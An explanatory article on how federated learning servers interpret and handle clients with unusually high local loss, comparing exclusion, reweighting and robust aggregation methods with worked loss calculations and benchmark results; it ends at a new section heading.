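# Outlier clients in federated learning: what high local loss means and how to treat it

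## What a client's local loss measures and what raises it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate holders, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the new parameters to a coordinating server, which combines them into a single global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, since typed messages and photographs are useful for training but private. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, distinguish this cross-device setting, with up to ten billion devices, most of which take part once or never, from a cross-silo setting, in which 2 to 100 institutions train together.

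Sometimes the global model does badly on one client's data. An engineer with ordinary access would then look at some of the misclassified examples, or at the records of users with low accuracy, as *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2019) describes. In federated learning, nobody at the server can do this. The server has model parameters and perhaps a few statistics, including the local loss, which is the average error of a model on one client's data. A high local loss may come from random noise, a systematic fault in the data, unusual but correct data, or deliberate tampering. These causes call for different treatments, and the difficulty with outlier clients (clients whose loss or update is far from that of most others) is choosing the treatment without seeing the data.

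### One round of federated averaging

Suppose client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples and all $K$ clients together hold $n$. Write $f_i(w)$ for the loss on example $i$ of a model with parameters $w$, and $P_k$ for the set of examples on client $k$. The client's local loss is then

$$F_k(w) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in P_k} f_i(w),$$

and training aims to find the $w$ that minimises the weighted sum

$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, F_k(w).$$

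The weights make $f(w)$ equal to the average loss over all the examples, as if they were pooled. A client with 5% of the examples gets 5% of the weight.

Federated averaging, or FedAvg, is the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed for this problem. It works in rounds:

1. The server picks a random set of clients and sends each of them the current global model, $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client splits its data into small batches. For each batch $b$ it computes the gradient of the loss and moves the parameters a small step against it, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell(w; b)$ is the loss on the batch and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It goes through its data one or more times in this way.
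3. The client returns the resulting model, $w_{t+1}^k$. The difference $w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ is its update.
4. The server averages the returned models, with weights proportional to the number of examples behind each, and the average becomes the new global model, $w_{t+1}$.

Avent and colleagues estimate that federated training on mobile devices typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices per round and takes 500 to 10,000 rounds.

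If every client takes part and makes only one step, on all its data, the average is exactly a gradient step on $f$. With more local steps this no longer holds, because each client moves towards the minimum of its own $F_k$ before the server averages. These minima differ when the data are heterogeneous, meaning that there are real differences between the clients' data distributions. McMahan and colleagues note that $F_k$ can then be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$. An unusually high loss on some client is therefore expected even when every device works and every participant is honest.

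FedAvg remains the most used aggregation algorithm, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025). Its weakness is that it takes a plain average. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists deceitful updates, uneven data and outliers among the things that can disrupt it. An average doesn't limit how far one extreme term can pull the result, so some robust aggregation rules use a median or something similar instead.

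### Which model, and whose data

"The client's loss" can mean at least four things, and papers on the subject do not always make clear which they use.

Unless otherwise stated, "local loss" here means $F_k(w_t)$, the loss of the global model on client $k$'s data before any local training. It measures how badly the global model fits that client's data.

The loss after local training, $F_k(w_{t+1}^k)$, is usually lower than the loss before it, but a low value can come from wrong labels or unusual data. Local training fits whatever labels the client has, so if a client has swapped the codes for two classes, its model learns the swapped codes and its local loss falls. Unusual data can produce the same large drop. Avent and colleagues mention the extreme case of a client whose examples all carry one label. A shared model may have great trouble serving such clients together, but the client's own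 model only has to predict that label every time.

Both numbers are computed on the client, so the server knows them only if the client sends them. The reported loss can differ from the true one because a client can lie. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, B and V P, 2026) describes a defence based on reported training losses. The server computes the relative change in each client's reported loss from one round to the next and reduces the weight of a client whose loss jumps, or stalls while still high. In a test with five clients and the MNIST set of handwritten digits, one client falsified its reports. After 20 rounds, the defended model reached 84% accuracy and plain FedAvg reached 41%. This comparison is hard to interpret because FedAvg does not use reported losses, so false reports cannot by themselves have lowered its accuracy,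 and the paper does not explain what else the malicious client did to the model. The test also does not include an attacker who reports a smooth, plausible series of losses.

A server that holds trusted data, a small clean dataset of its own, can compute the loss itself instead of relying on the client's report. It does this by running the client's returned model $w_{t+1}^k$ on that dataset. The client cannot falsify the result, but this loss measures how well the model does on the server's examples, which may not resemble the client's. For example, a hospital that treats a disease absent from the trusted data may train a model that is better for its own patients but slightly worse on the server's set. Avent and colleagues observe that some defences against poisoning need clean data representative of the whole population, and a server that cannot see its clients' data cannot easily collect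 such a dataset.

Many methods compare clients' updates instead of their losses. *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026) defines outlier clients as those whose updates differ significantly from the others', and names model poisoning, corrupted local datasets and extreme concept drift as causes. A client with an unusually high loss may still send an ordinary update. For example, if a client's labels are random, with two equally likely classes, and the global model gives each class a probability of one half, the loss stays high. No change of parameters would reduce it except by fitting chance patterns in the sample, so the gradient is near zero and the update is small. Conversely, a client with ordinary data and an ordinary loss can be an outlier in its update if it sends back an altered model.

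The choice of signal also affects which clients a server detects. In the experiments of *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning*, a detector that compared updates flagged the client with poisoned labels in all five runs and the one with a corrupted dataset in four. It flagged the client with noisy labels in at most three, too few to meet the threshold for calling it an outlier. Later rounds were less informative than early ones, because FedAvg keeps sending every client the same average and their models become more alike. A server cannot compare clients' updates under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that protects privacy by letting the server see only the combined update of many clients.

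### Four causes of a high loss

*Noise* is random, unintended corruption of labels or inputs. In an example from Avent and colleagues, a person using an app accidentally taps "not relevant" under a recommendation, and the phone stores a wrong label. They also mention a low-resolution camera whose output the software scales up, which corrupts the input. A wrong label raises the loss because the model has learned from mostly correct labels and gives the recorded one a low probability. A degraded image raises it because the model spreads its probability over several classes. Accidental taps follow no rule that a model could learn from the input, so part of the loss remains however long training goes on. Noise can still affect gradients in a measurable way. In *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data* (2024), the server sorts clients into a clean and a noisy group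 by the size of their gradients in the first round.

*Erroneous data* are systematically wrong because of a fault. Augenstein and colleagues simulated a banking app that reads handwriting on cheques. A software update inverts the pixel intensities on half of the phones, so that dark becomes light, and the model then misreads most of the handwriting on those phones. The developers see users correcting the app more often but cannot tell the cause from this. The experiment measured accuracy, but the loss would rise too, because the inputs no longer resemble the training data while their labels remain correct. Such faults are common enough that the simulation's own dataset, Federated EMNIST, stores pixel intensities with the opposite sign to a widely distributed version of MNIST.

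In that experiment, 62.5% of users fell into the low-accuracy group with the bug present and 25% with it gone. If the cut-off for the group stayed the same, these figures are consistent with all the affected users and a quarter of the unaffected ones scoring low. One in five low-accuracy users would then have been unaffected by the bug and scored low only because the model classified their handwriting poorly.

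*Heterogeneity* covers cases where clients' data are correct but different. In *Training Together, Diagnosing Better*, the US National Institutes of Health and University College London used FedAvg to train a shared model to diagnose collagen VI-related dystrophies, a group of rare muscle diseases. The two sites differed in imaging protocols, equipment and preprocessing, and some disease classes were scarce at one site or the other. The researchers resized and normalised all the images, which removes some of the differences but not those in patients or in the mix of diagnoses. A model fitted mainly to one site's images will tend to give the right class a lower probability for images from the other site.

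Avent and colleagues divide heterogeneity more finely, and the kind of heterogeneity affects what training can do about the loss. The inputs may differ while the rule from input to label stays the same, as when people write the same letters with different strokes. The labels may differ in frequency, as with kangaroos, which are seen mainly in Australia and in zoos. The same label may look different from place to place, as when parked cars are covered in snow in some regions. Clients may also hold very different amounts of data, and those with little data have little influence on the model they receive. In all these cases one model could in principle serve everyone, given enough capacity and enough examples of each kind.

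A shared model cannot achieve low loss on every client when the same input has different correct labels on different clients, as with the next word in a sentence or the sentiment of a remark. Suppose nine out of ten clients label an input A and the tenth labels it B, with equal amounts of data. The shared model that minimises the average loss gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. The loss on this input is then 0.105 for the majority and 2.30 for the tenth client. Both labels are correct, and more rounds of training will not change these losses.

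The same thing happens to single records. *Global Outlier Detection in a Federated Learning Setting with Isolation Forest* (2024) gives the example of patients with a condition that is rare in their region. These patients look like outliers in the data of a local medical centre, but they may not be unusual in the combined data from all centres.

*Poisoning* is deliberate. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data and lets the client train as usual. The typical case, according to the survey by P V and colleagues, is label flipping, in which the attacker swaps particular labels or shuffles them at random. Flipped labels raise the global model's loss on that client, just as accidental labeling errors do. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker leaves the labels correct and makes small changes to the inputs, so the client's loss may not stand out.

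In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself, regardless of the data. A Byzantine client is one that may send anything, through fault or malice. Its local loss can be normal because its data may be clean, but if the altered update damages the global model, $F_k(w_t)$ rises for the honest clients. Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, since altered data produce an altered update, and they conjecture that controlling the update directly is a stronger attack.

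Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack is meant to lower the model's overall accuracy, while a targeted attack, or backdoor, changes the model's behaviour on only a few inputs. For example, an attacker might add a small mark to training pictures of green cars and label them "bird", so that the trained model calls any green car with the mark a bird. Avent and colleagues warn that even measuring accuracy on each client separately may fail to reveal a backdoor, because the model still performs well overall.

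### The same loss from different causes

Classifiers commonly use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Take a model with ten classes that gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other nine, about 0.011 each. An example with a correct label costs $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$. An example with a wrong label costs $-\ln 0.0111 = 4.50$. If 40% of a client's labels are wrong, its mean loss is

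$$0.6 \times 0.105 + 0.4 \times 4.50 = 1.86.$$

For comparison, a model that guesses, giving every class 0.1, has a loss of 2.30.

The calculation needs only the share of wrong labels. With 40% of the examples mislabelled, it gives 1.86 whether users made mistakes, a faulty script shifted their label codes, or an attacker changed them. Real models do not spread the remaining probability evenly, so labelling a cat as a dog may raise the loss less than labelling it as a lorry, and a systematic swap can raise it more or less than random errors. That difference depends on which classes are confused, not on whether anyone intended it.

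A client whose labels are all correct can have the same loss if its data are unfamiliar to the model. The mean cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the recorded labels, so the loss is 1.86 whenever that geometric mean is $e^{-1.86}$, or about 0.155. The model might give the true label a probability of 0.155 on every image, or 0.9 on half of them and 0.027 on the other half. It might also give 0.9 on 60% and 0.011 on 40%, because it is confidently wrong about a kind of image that was rare in its training data. In that last case, even the client's per-example losses would match those of the client with 40% wrong labels.

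The same model gives a global objective of 0.123 when one of 100 equal-sized clients has a loss of 1.86 and the rest have 0.105, so the outlier is hard to detect from the average alone. If an attacker relabels 2% of a client's examples to plant a backdoor, that client's loss is 0.19, well within the range that ordinary differences between clients might produce. At the very start of training, when the classifier still gives every class a probability of about 0.1, all clients have a loss near 2.30 whatever the state of their labels. The gap in loss between clean and mislabelled data opens only as the classifier learns, whereas differences between updates are clearest in the early rounds.

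### Four responses

The server can exclude the client permanently or temporarily, as Islam does in *FairEquityFL* (2025) by suspending clients whose accuracy or loss crosses a threshold. It can instead give the client more weight in training, so that the global model improves where it performs worst. The client, or whoever maintains its software, can find and correct the fault in its data and then rejoin the training. Or the client can leave its data unchanged and fine-tune its own model.

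Fine-tuning can be local or global. In local fine-tuning, a client takes the finished global model and trains its own copy further on its own data. The steps are the same as in a round of FedAvg, except that the client keeps the result for its own predictions and sends nothing back. If its labels are wrong, the errors affect only its own model. In global fine-tuning, the server runs further rounds of shared training with a chosen set of clients, such as those with the highest losses, and the result replaces the global model for everyone. Either method could improve the model for a hospital that has just joined with unusual patients, but global fine-tuning would also change every other hospital's model.

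## The case for excluding or down-weighting high-loss clients

People who favour exclusion judge a client by its effect on the global model, not by the cause of its high loss. A client with a broken sensor, a careless annotator or malicious intent can send updates that make the model worse for everyone else, and the server can leave those updates out without knowing which problem the client has. Talukder, Rana and colleagues argue in *Empowering Clients* (2025) that exclusion is justified even though the client loses its influence on the global model, because poor data already limit how well the client's own model can do and keeping the client in risks a worse model for all. Morafah, Chang and colleagues add in *Federated Learning Client Pruning for Noisy Labels* (2024) that the server mostly discards misleading information. They concede that recovering the true labels would be better, but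 that requires a well-trained global model, which is hard to get while the noisy clients are still taking part.

Talukder and colleagues define a client as $\epsilon$-bad if including it in ordinary federated averaging raises the loss of the fully trained global model by more than $\epsilon$. To apply this definition literally, the server would have to train once with all clients and once more without each client in turn, so practical methods use a proxy that takes less computation, usually a loss.

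Whether a client is $\epsilon$-bad depends on whose data go into the global loss. In the earlier example, nine of ten equal clients label an input A and the tenth correctly labels it B. After training on all ten, the nine have a loss of 0.105. Without the tenth client their loss falls almost to zero, so on their data the tenth client is $\epsilon$-bad at any $\epsilon$ up to about 0.1. Averaged over all ten clients, however, the loss is lower when the tenth client is included in training. With it, the average is 0.325. If the model trained without it gives B a probability of 0.001, the tenth client's loss is 6.9 and the average is 0.69. Talukder and colleagues accept that their approach may treat some good clients with unusual data as bad, and they see $\epsilon$ as a way to tune how often that happens.

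### Ranking clients on trusted data

ClipFL, the method of Morafah and colleagues, permanently removes clients after a trial period. In the main experiments, the server picks ten of the 100 clients at random in each round. For the first 80 rounds, it tests every returned model on a clean validation set, averages the five most accurate, and gives each of the other five clients a penalty point. It then drops the 50 clients with the most points and continues ordinary federated averaging with the rest for another 40 rounds.

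The trial is long because a single round gives the server little evidence about a client. Early on, a clean client's model may do badly just because it has had too little training, and unusual data can lower its accuracy as much as wrong labels do. With 80 rounds, each client appears about eight times, so one bad result matters less. However, the score is a count of failures, not a rate, so a client that the server happens to pick twelve times can collect more points than a worse one that it picks four times.

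*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that chooses which clients to exclude anew in each round. The server computes the loss of each returned model on its trusted data and splits the losses into two groups with two-means clustering. The clustering starts with the lowest and highest losses as the two centres, then repeatedly assigns each loss to the nearer centre and moves each centre to the mean of its group until the groups stop changing. The server averages the models in the low-loss group and ignores the rest. Unlike some older defences, this method doesn't require the number of malicious clients to be known.

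*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) uses the same losses without forming groups. The server sorts the returned models from lowest to highest trusted loss and starts with the best one. It then adds the next model to the average as long as doing so lowers the average's trusted loss, and stops at the first model that brings no improvement. The result may be a single client's model in one round and the average of all the models in another.

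Both methods rest on an argument in which motives play no part. Write $f(x)$ for the true loss of a model $x$ over the whole population and $f_S(x)$ for its loss on the trusted data, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\delta$. Let $x^*$ be the returned model with the lowest trusted loss, and let $x_1, \dots, x_H$ be the models from the $H$ honest clients. Since $x^*$ has a trusted loss no higher than that of any honest model,

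$$f(x^*) \le f_S(x^*) + \delta \le \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} f_S(x_i) + \delta \le \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} f(x_i) + 2\delta.$$

The winning model may come from an attacker, but if so, it is about as good as an honest client's.

This applies to a server that keeps only one model. An average of several neural networks can be worse than each of them, so FedGreed tests each average before accepting it. The bound concerns only the average loss, so it does not rule out backdoors, and neither set of experiments includes backdoors. $\delta$ is small only if the trusted data resemble the population.

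### Using the clients' own losses

A server without trusted data can ask the clients how well the global model does on their data. This is what happens in auto-weighted robust federated learning, or ARFL, from Li, Ngai and colleagues (2021), in *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources*. Each chosen client measures the loss of the global model on its training data, trains as usual, and returns both the loss and the new model. The server chooses the clients' weights $\alpha_k$ together with the model parameters, by minimising

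$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k F_k(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{k} \frac{\alpha_k^2}{n_k},$$

where the weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. The first sum is smallest when all the weight goes to the client with the lowest loss. The second is smallest when weights follow the amount of data, as in FedAvg. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and it comes from a bound on the expected loss that gets looser as the weights concentrate on fewer examples.

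For a fixed model the best weights have an exact formula. Sort the clients by loss. The $p$ clients with the lowest losses get positive weights and the others get zero. If $M_p$ is the number of examples the $p$ clients hold together and $\bar F_p$ is their average loss, then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k}{M_p}\max\!\left(0,\; 1 + \frac{M_p(\bar F_p - F_k)}{\lambda}\right).$$

A client whose loss is below the average gets more than its share of the weight, and a client whose loss is above the average gets less, with its weight reaching zero once its loss reaches $\bar F_p + \lambda/M_p$.

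Suppose ten clients hold equal amounts of data and $\lambda$ equals the total number of examples, the value that Li and colleagues use for corrupted data. Nine clients have a loss of 0.105 and the tenth has a loss of 0.8. The tenth gets a weight of 0.037 instead of 0.1. If its loss is 1.86, like that of the client with 40% wrong labels in the earlier calculation, its weight is zero because the cut-off in this example is 1.22. If it falsely reports a loss of zero, its weight is 0.109, more than an honest client gets. Li and colleagues assume that attackers corrupt their data but don't collude, and they don't test false loss reports.

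A loss-based cut-off can also fail if corrupted clients pull the model towards their own data. The loss of the honest majority then rises, the cut-off rises with it, and the corrupted clients keep their weight. An honest outlier, meanwhile, can remain excluded. Once its weight is zero, the model stops learning from its data, so its loss is likely to stay high, which keeps its weight at zero.

In Talukder and colleagues' FedSRC system, clients with high loss exclude themselves. The server collects the training losses from the last round through a protocol that hides which client sent each one. It computes their median $m$ and their typical deviation $s$ from that median, then sends every client the threshold $m + a s$, where $a$ might be 1.5. Each client that receives the global model first measures the model's loss on its own data. If the loss is over the threshold, the client usually skips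 the round, which saves it the training and the upload. To keep honest outliers from disappearing, clients over the threshold still take part, say, 10% of the time.

Each client also adjusts the threshold with an index $R$, which is higher the fewer classes it holds and the less evenly it holds them. The personal threshold is the common one multiplied by $1 - \beta R$. As printed, this is stricter for clients with skewed data. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $R = 0.4$, for example, the client has to get below 80% of the common threshold. A stricter threshold could help because clients with few classes sometimes had a low loss even when their data were noisy. But Talukder and colleagues describe the adjustment as more lenient for clients with skewed data and explain their results that way too, so it is unclear which direction they tested.

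FedSRC depends on clients following the protocol. Talukder and colleagues consider an attacker who tampers with a sensor, but not one who controls the device, since such an attacker would not withdraw.

### Rules that compare updates

An older family of methods ignores losses altogether and limits the influence of unusual updates. The *coordinate-wise median* handles each model parameter separately. The server lines up the values that the clients sent for that parameter and keeps the middle one. The *geometric median* treats each update $u_k$ as a single point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and is the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to all of them,

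$$z = \arg\min_{z} \sum_{k} \lVert z - u_k \rVert.$$

A version for federated learning weights each distance by the client's amount of data.

*Krum* picks one of the updates that clients sent. Suppose there are $K$ clients and at most $b$ of them are malicious. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to the $K - b - 2$ nearest other updates, then uses the update with the lowest total. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest totals.

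These rules need no trusted data or honest reporting, but they treat unusual updates as suspect. Suppose three clients each learn something that the others have no data on, and their updates are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the global model learns nothing from any of them. Krum keeps one update and drops the other two. The geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the mean in this case. A server with suitable trusted data could test each update and find that it helps.

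Krum can also fail when the attackers resemble one another. With ten clients and five expected attackers, Krum totals each update's distances to its three nearest neighbours and favours low totals. Five attackers who all swap the labels in the same way each have four close neighbours, more than enough for a low total. In experiments by Kritharakis and colleagues, Krum reached 48.7% accuracy on the MNIST digits under this attack and Multi-Krum reached 49.8%, while clustering by trusted loss reached 98.4%.

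### Accuracy with corrupted and malicious clients

All of these groups tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The models and training schedules differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Method | Bad clients | FedAvg | Best rule that compares updates | The method itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARFL (2021) | 50%, labels shuffled | 47.0 | 52.3 (Multi-Krum) | 69.7 |
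| ClipFL (2024) | 50%, with 80% of their labels wrong | 42.2 | not tested | 59.1 |
| Loss-based clustering (2025) | 50%, labels swapped | 31.8 | 65.1 (Multi-Krum) | 64.9 |
| FedGreed (2025), mildly skewed data | 50%, labels swapped | 30.9 | 33.7 (trimmed mean) | 61.6 |
| FedGreed (2025), strongly skewed data | 50%, noise added to updates | 10.6 | 18.9 (Krum) | 10.1 |
| FedSRC (2025), skewed data | 30%, mixed label and input faults | 55.2 | 52.9 (trimmed mean) | 56.8 |

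The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages what is left.

The ARFL result is the clearest success. FedAvg reached 73.6% with no corruption, so ARFL recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shuffled labels. It did the same on FEMNIST, the handwriting set, where half of 1,039 writers had shuffled labels. ARFL reached 81.4% there, against 39.7% for FedAvg, whose results varied widely between runs. A third task was to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with one client per speaking role and half of them corrupted in the same way. ARFL reached 51.6%. Honest clients differ from each other on this task, and FedAvg with no defence reached 47.7%, ahead of both rules that compare updates, the geometric median (32.5%) and Multi-Krum (24.5%).

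When the data were spread evenly at random, 94% to 98% of the clients ClipFL removed were noisy, with FedAvg as the base method on CIFAR-10. With uneven data and half the labels at noisy clients wrong, the share fell to 72%, and to 66% with a different base method, FedNova. Removing clients at random would give 50%. The server removed 50 clients and exactly 50 were noisy, so at 66% it removed 17 clean clients and kept 17 noisy ones. Accuracy still rose, from 46.9% to 53.0%. Across four base methods and eight settings, ClipFL lowered accuracy in three of 32 cases.

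FedGreed tolerated more attackers than any rule that compares updates. When the data were mildly skewed and eight of ten clients swapped labels, it reached 52.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while none of the alternatives exceeded 10%. But it failed when the data were strongly skewed and attackers added random noise to their updates. Three such attackers reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10%, no better than guessing. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it reached 19.4% with three such attackers, while Multi-Krum reached 79.8%.

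Kritharakis and colleagues attribute FedGreed's failure to the honest clients' models. When each honest client holds only a few classes, its model does badly on trusted data that contain all ten, and its loss can be close to that of a noisy model. The guarantee still holds, but it only ensures a model about as good as a typical honest one, which is of little use by itself under strong skew.

FedSRC gained less. It had the highest accuracy in all eight comparisons, but it led plain FedAvg by between 1 and 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10. On FEMNIST it reached 78.0%, against 74.9% for FedAvg. Talukder and colleagues give equal weight to the savings from letting clients sit out, which reduced computation by up to 55% and communication by up to 30%. With the best setting on FEMNIST, about 37% of the clients sat out although only 30% were bad, so at least one in ten of the good clients must have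 withdrawn.

### Bad data that do little harm

The argument for ignoring the cause of a high loss assumes that data the model fits badly also damage it. Several of the same experiments contradict this. When Li and colleagues added heavy noise to the images of half the clients, FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.6%, the same as with clean data, and ARFL's was 73.3%. With wrong labels, plain FedAvg did better than ClipFL on CIFAR-10 as long as fewer than about 30% of the labels at the noisy clients were wrong, even when 80% of the clients were noisy. A client with 20% of its labels wrong still trains on the 80% that are right, and the model is more accurate when that client is included.

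In *Impact of Labeling Inaccuracy and Image Noise on Tooth Segmentation*, Rubak, Naveed and colleagues (2025) trained a model to outline teeth on 2,066 panoramic dental X-rays from six institutions. They pooled the images, divided them at random among five simulated clients, and tampered with one client's data. In one version, they thickened the dentists' outlines and sometimes deleted a tooth, to imitate hurried annotation. In another, they added random noise to the images. They exaggerated both faults to get a measurable effect.

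In both versions, the tampered client had a higher training loss than the other four, and its loss fell more slowly. Rubak and colleagues propose that the server temporarily exclude any client whose loss exceeds the median by more than a set threshold. They did not test this rule at any threshold; in their exclusion experiment, they removed the tampered client from the start. Losses would also vary more between real clinics with different machines and patients than between five random samples from one pool, which would make a threshold harder to choose.

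Whether high loss reveals the tampered client depends on which loss the server receives. The client's validation loss, on images with the same faults, was similar to the other clients'. Rubak and colleagues suspect the cause is batch normalisation, a step in the network that adjusts to the current data during training but stays fixed during validation. They have not confirmed this.

The gain from exclusion was small and depended on the measure. Removing the badly labelled client reduced the average distance between predicted and true outlines from 1.46 to 1.33 pixels, but the median Dice score, which rates the overlap between the predicted and true tooth area from 0 to 1, fell from 0.9488 to 0.9479. Keeping the client with noisy images gave the better median on all five measures. Removing a client also removed a fifth of the training images, and Rubak and colleagues suggest that the added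 noise may have helped the model generalise, as deliberately added noise sometimes does.

High loss correctly identified the faulty client here, but excluding that client helped little or not at all. Exclusion helps when the faults are severe and widespread, as when half the clients have shuffled labels.

### Trusted data and thresholds

The experiments took their trusted data from the benchmarks. Morafah and colleagues set aside 5,000 CIFAR-10 images before dividing the rest among the clients, and the clustering and FedGreed experiments used part of each benchmark's test set. The server's data therefore had correct labels and the same mix of classes as the clients' combined data. For real systems, Morafah and colleagues suggest public health datasets, paid annotators with experts checking their work, or artificial images. They tested artificial images using 10,000 pictures from the image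 generator Stable Diffusion, and lost at most 0.65 percentage points compared with real validation data. This is encouraging for common subjects such as cats and lorries, which appear often in the generator's training data, but an image generator is less likely to draw a rare disease correctly.

Ranking client models by their average loss on a trusted dataset can penalize clients with minority data, even when the dataset has the right overall mix. Suppose 1% of the trusted examples show a rare condition, and a hospital that treats it returns a model whose loss is lower by 2.0 on those examples and higher by 0.03 on the others. The average loss changes by $-0.01 \times 2.0 + 0.99 \times 0.03 = +0.0097$, so the model ranks below one that learned nothing about the condition. The server can still send the finished model to an excluded hospital, but that model will have learned nothing from the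 hospital's patients.

Most of the methods also need the operator to set a removal percentage or a threshold, and in the main experiments that setting matched the true share of bad clients. Morafah and colleagues removed 30%, 50% or 80% of the clients when that same percentage was noisy. When they tried other percentages with half the clients noisy, accuracy began to fall once they removed more than 60%. Talukder and colleagues tuned their threshold so that 70% of clients took part, which was the share of good ones. Krum and Multi-Krum, the competing rules, also received the true number of attackers. An operator who cannot see the data doesn't know any of these figures. Loss-based clustering and FedGreed have an advantage here because neither needs an estimate of how many clients are bad.

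Li and colleagues chose $\lambda$ according to whether the data was corrupted. They set it to the total number of examples for corrupted data and to 10,000 times that for clean data. In the example with ten clients, the larger value gives the client with a loss of 1.86 a weight of 0.09998 instead of zero, which makes the method almost identical to FedAvg. ARFL's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 data, 73.4% compared with 73.6% for FedAvg, therefore doesn't show how the smaller value would affect honest clients.

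Some of these methods exclude clients even when none are bad. ClipFL removes whatever percentage the operator has set. Two-means clustering always discards the client with the highest loss, unless all losses are equal. With trusted losses of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.58, it excludes the fourth client, although the gap may mean nothing. On evenly spread data, this barely reduced accuracy because the other clients held the same kinds of examples. In FedSRC, if honest losses follow a bell curve and $a$ is 1.5, about 7% of clients sit out a round in which nothing is wrong. FedGreed, by contrast, keeps every client if each added model lowers the trusted loss.

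## The case for giving high-loss clients more weight

A server that excludes a client for its high loss may discard the data that would most improve the global model. Researchers who would give such a client more weight attribute the high loss to the model rather than the data. Some of them want a model that works tolerably for every client. Others want to reach a given accuracy sooner, and see little benefit in training on data that the model already predicts well.

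### The worst mixture of clients

FedAvg minimises the average loss over the training examples, which is the right target only if the people who later use the model resemble those who supplied the training data. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, see no reason to expect this. Whether a phone takes part in training may depend on its connection and on whether it is charging. They imagine a developer who trains a model on expensive phones, where 70% of the owners are technical users. The developer then releases it to a public in which most people own other phones and 5% are technical users.

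Their method, agnostic federated learning or AFL, prepares for any mixture of the clients. It looks for the model that does best on the mixture that suits it least:

$$\min_w \max_{\alpha} \sum_k \alpha_k F_k(w),$$

where the weights $\alpha_k$ cannot be negative and add up to one. If every such mixture is allowed, the inner maximum puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. Training then minimises the loss of the worst-off client.

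In the earlier example, nine clients label an input A and a tenth labels it B. Minimising the average loss leaves the tenth client with a loss of 2.30. AFL gives each label a probability of one half, so all ten clients have a loss of 0.693. The tenth client's loss is much lower, but the average rises from 0.325 to 0.693.

Mohri and colleagues use a similar case to prove that more data cannot close the gap between the two approaches. Two clients of equal size share one input. Its label is always 1 at the first client, but 1 half the time and 0 the other half at the second. Minimising the average loss assigns label 1 a probability of 0.75 and produces losses of 0.288 and 0.837. AFL assigns it a probability of 0.5, and both losses are 0.693. The worst loss is therefore 0.144 lower under AFL, however many examples the clients hold.

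In the same case, no model can get the second client's loss below 0.693, because its labels are random, with two equally likely values. AFL has treated that client fairly if the randomness reflects real variety, such as two equally common next words in a sentence. But if it comes from labeling errors, AFL has made the model useless to the first client in order to fit those errors, a danger that the proof does not address.

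AFL also has practical limits. Its guarantee for new data depends on the client with the fewest examples, and *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that this makes the guarantee loose when each device holds only a few hundred examples. When there are very many clients, Mohri and colleagues prefer to apply the method to clusters of them, but then someone has to decide how to group them.

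### Weights that grow with the loss

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, consider AFL too rigid because it attends only to the worst client. They propose q-FFL, which has an adjustable setting $q$ and minimises

$$f_q(w) = \sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\, F_k(w)^{q+1},$$

where $p_k$ is the client's ordinary weight, such as its share of the examples. The gradient of this sum is $\sum_k p_k F_k^q \nabla F_k$, so each client influences the model in proportion to $p_k F_k^q$. At $q=0$ these are the weights of FedAvg, and as $q$ grows the method approaches AFL.

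Suppose four clients of equal size have a loss of 0.5 and a fifth has a loss of 2.0. The fifth client's share of the weight is 20% at $q=0$, 50% at $q=1$ and 80% at $q=2$.

To train this way, each client measures the global model's loss on its data, $F_k$, trains as usual, and multiplies its update by $F_k^q$. It also sends a second number, which the server uses to take shorter steps where the objective is steep, so the operator doesn't have to retune the step size for each $q$. Across the datasets tested, the method reduced the variance in accuracy between devices by 45% on average, with the same mean accuracy.

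Since $q$ has no correct value, the usual practice is to train several models with different values and choose among them. The method also relies on each client to report its loss honestly. A dishonest client can gain influence by exaggerating its loss, whereas under ARFL it would do so by understating it.

### Selecting clients by loss

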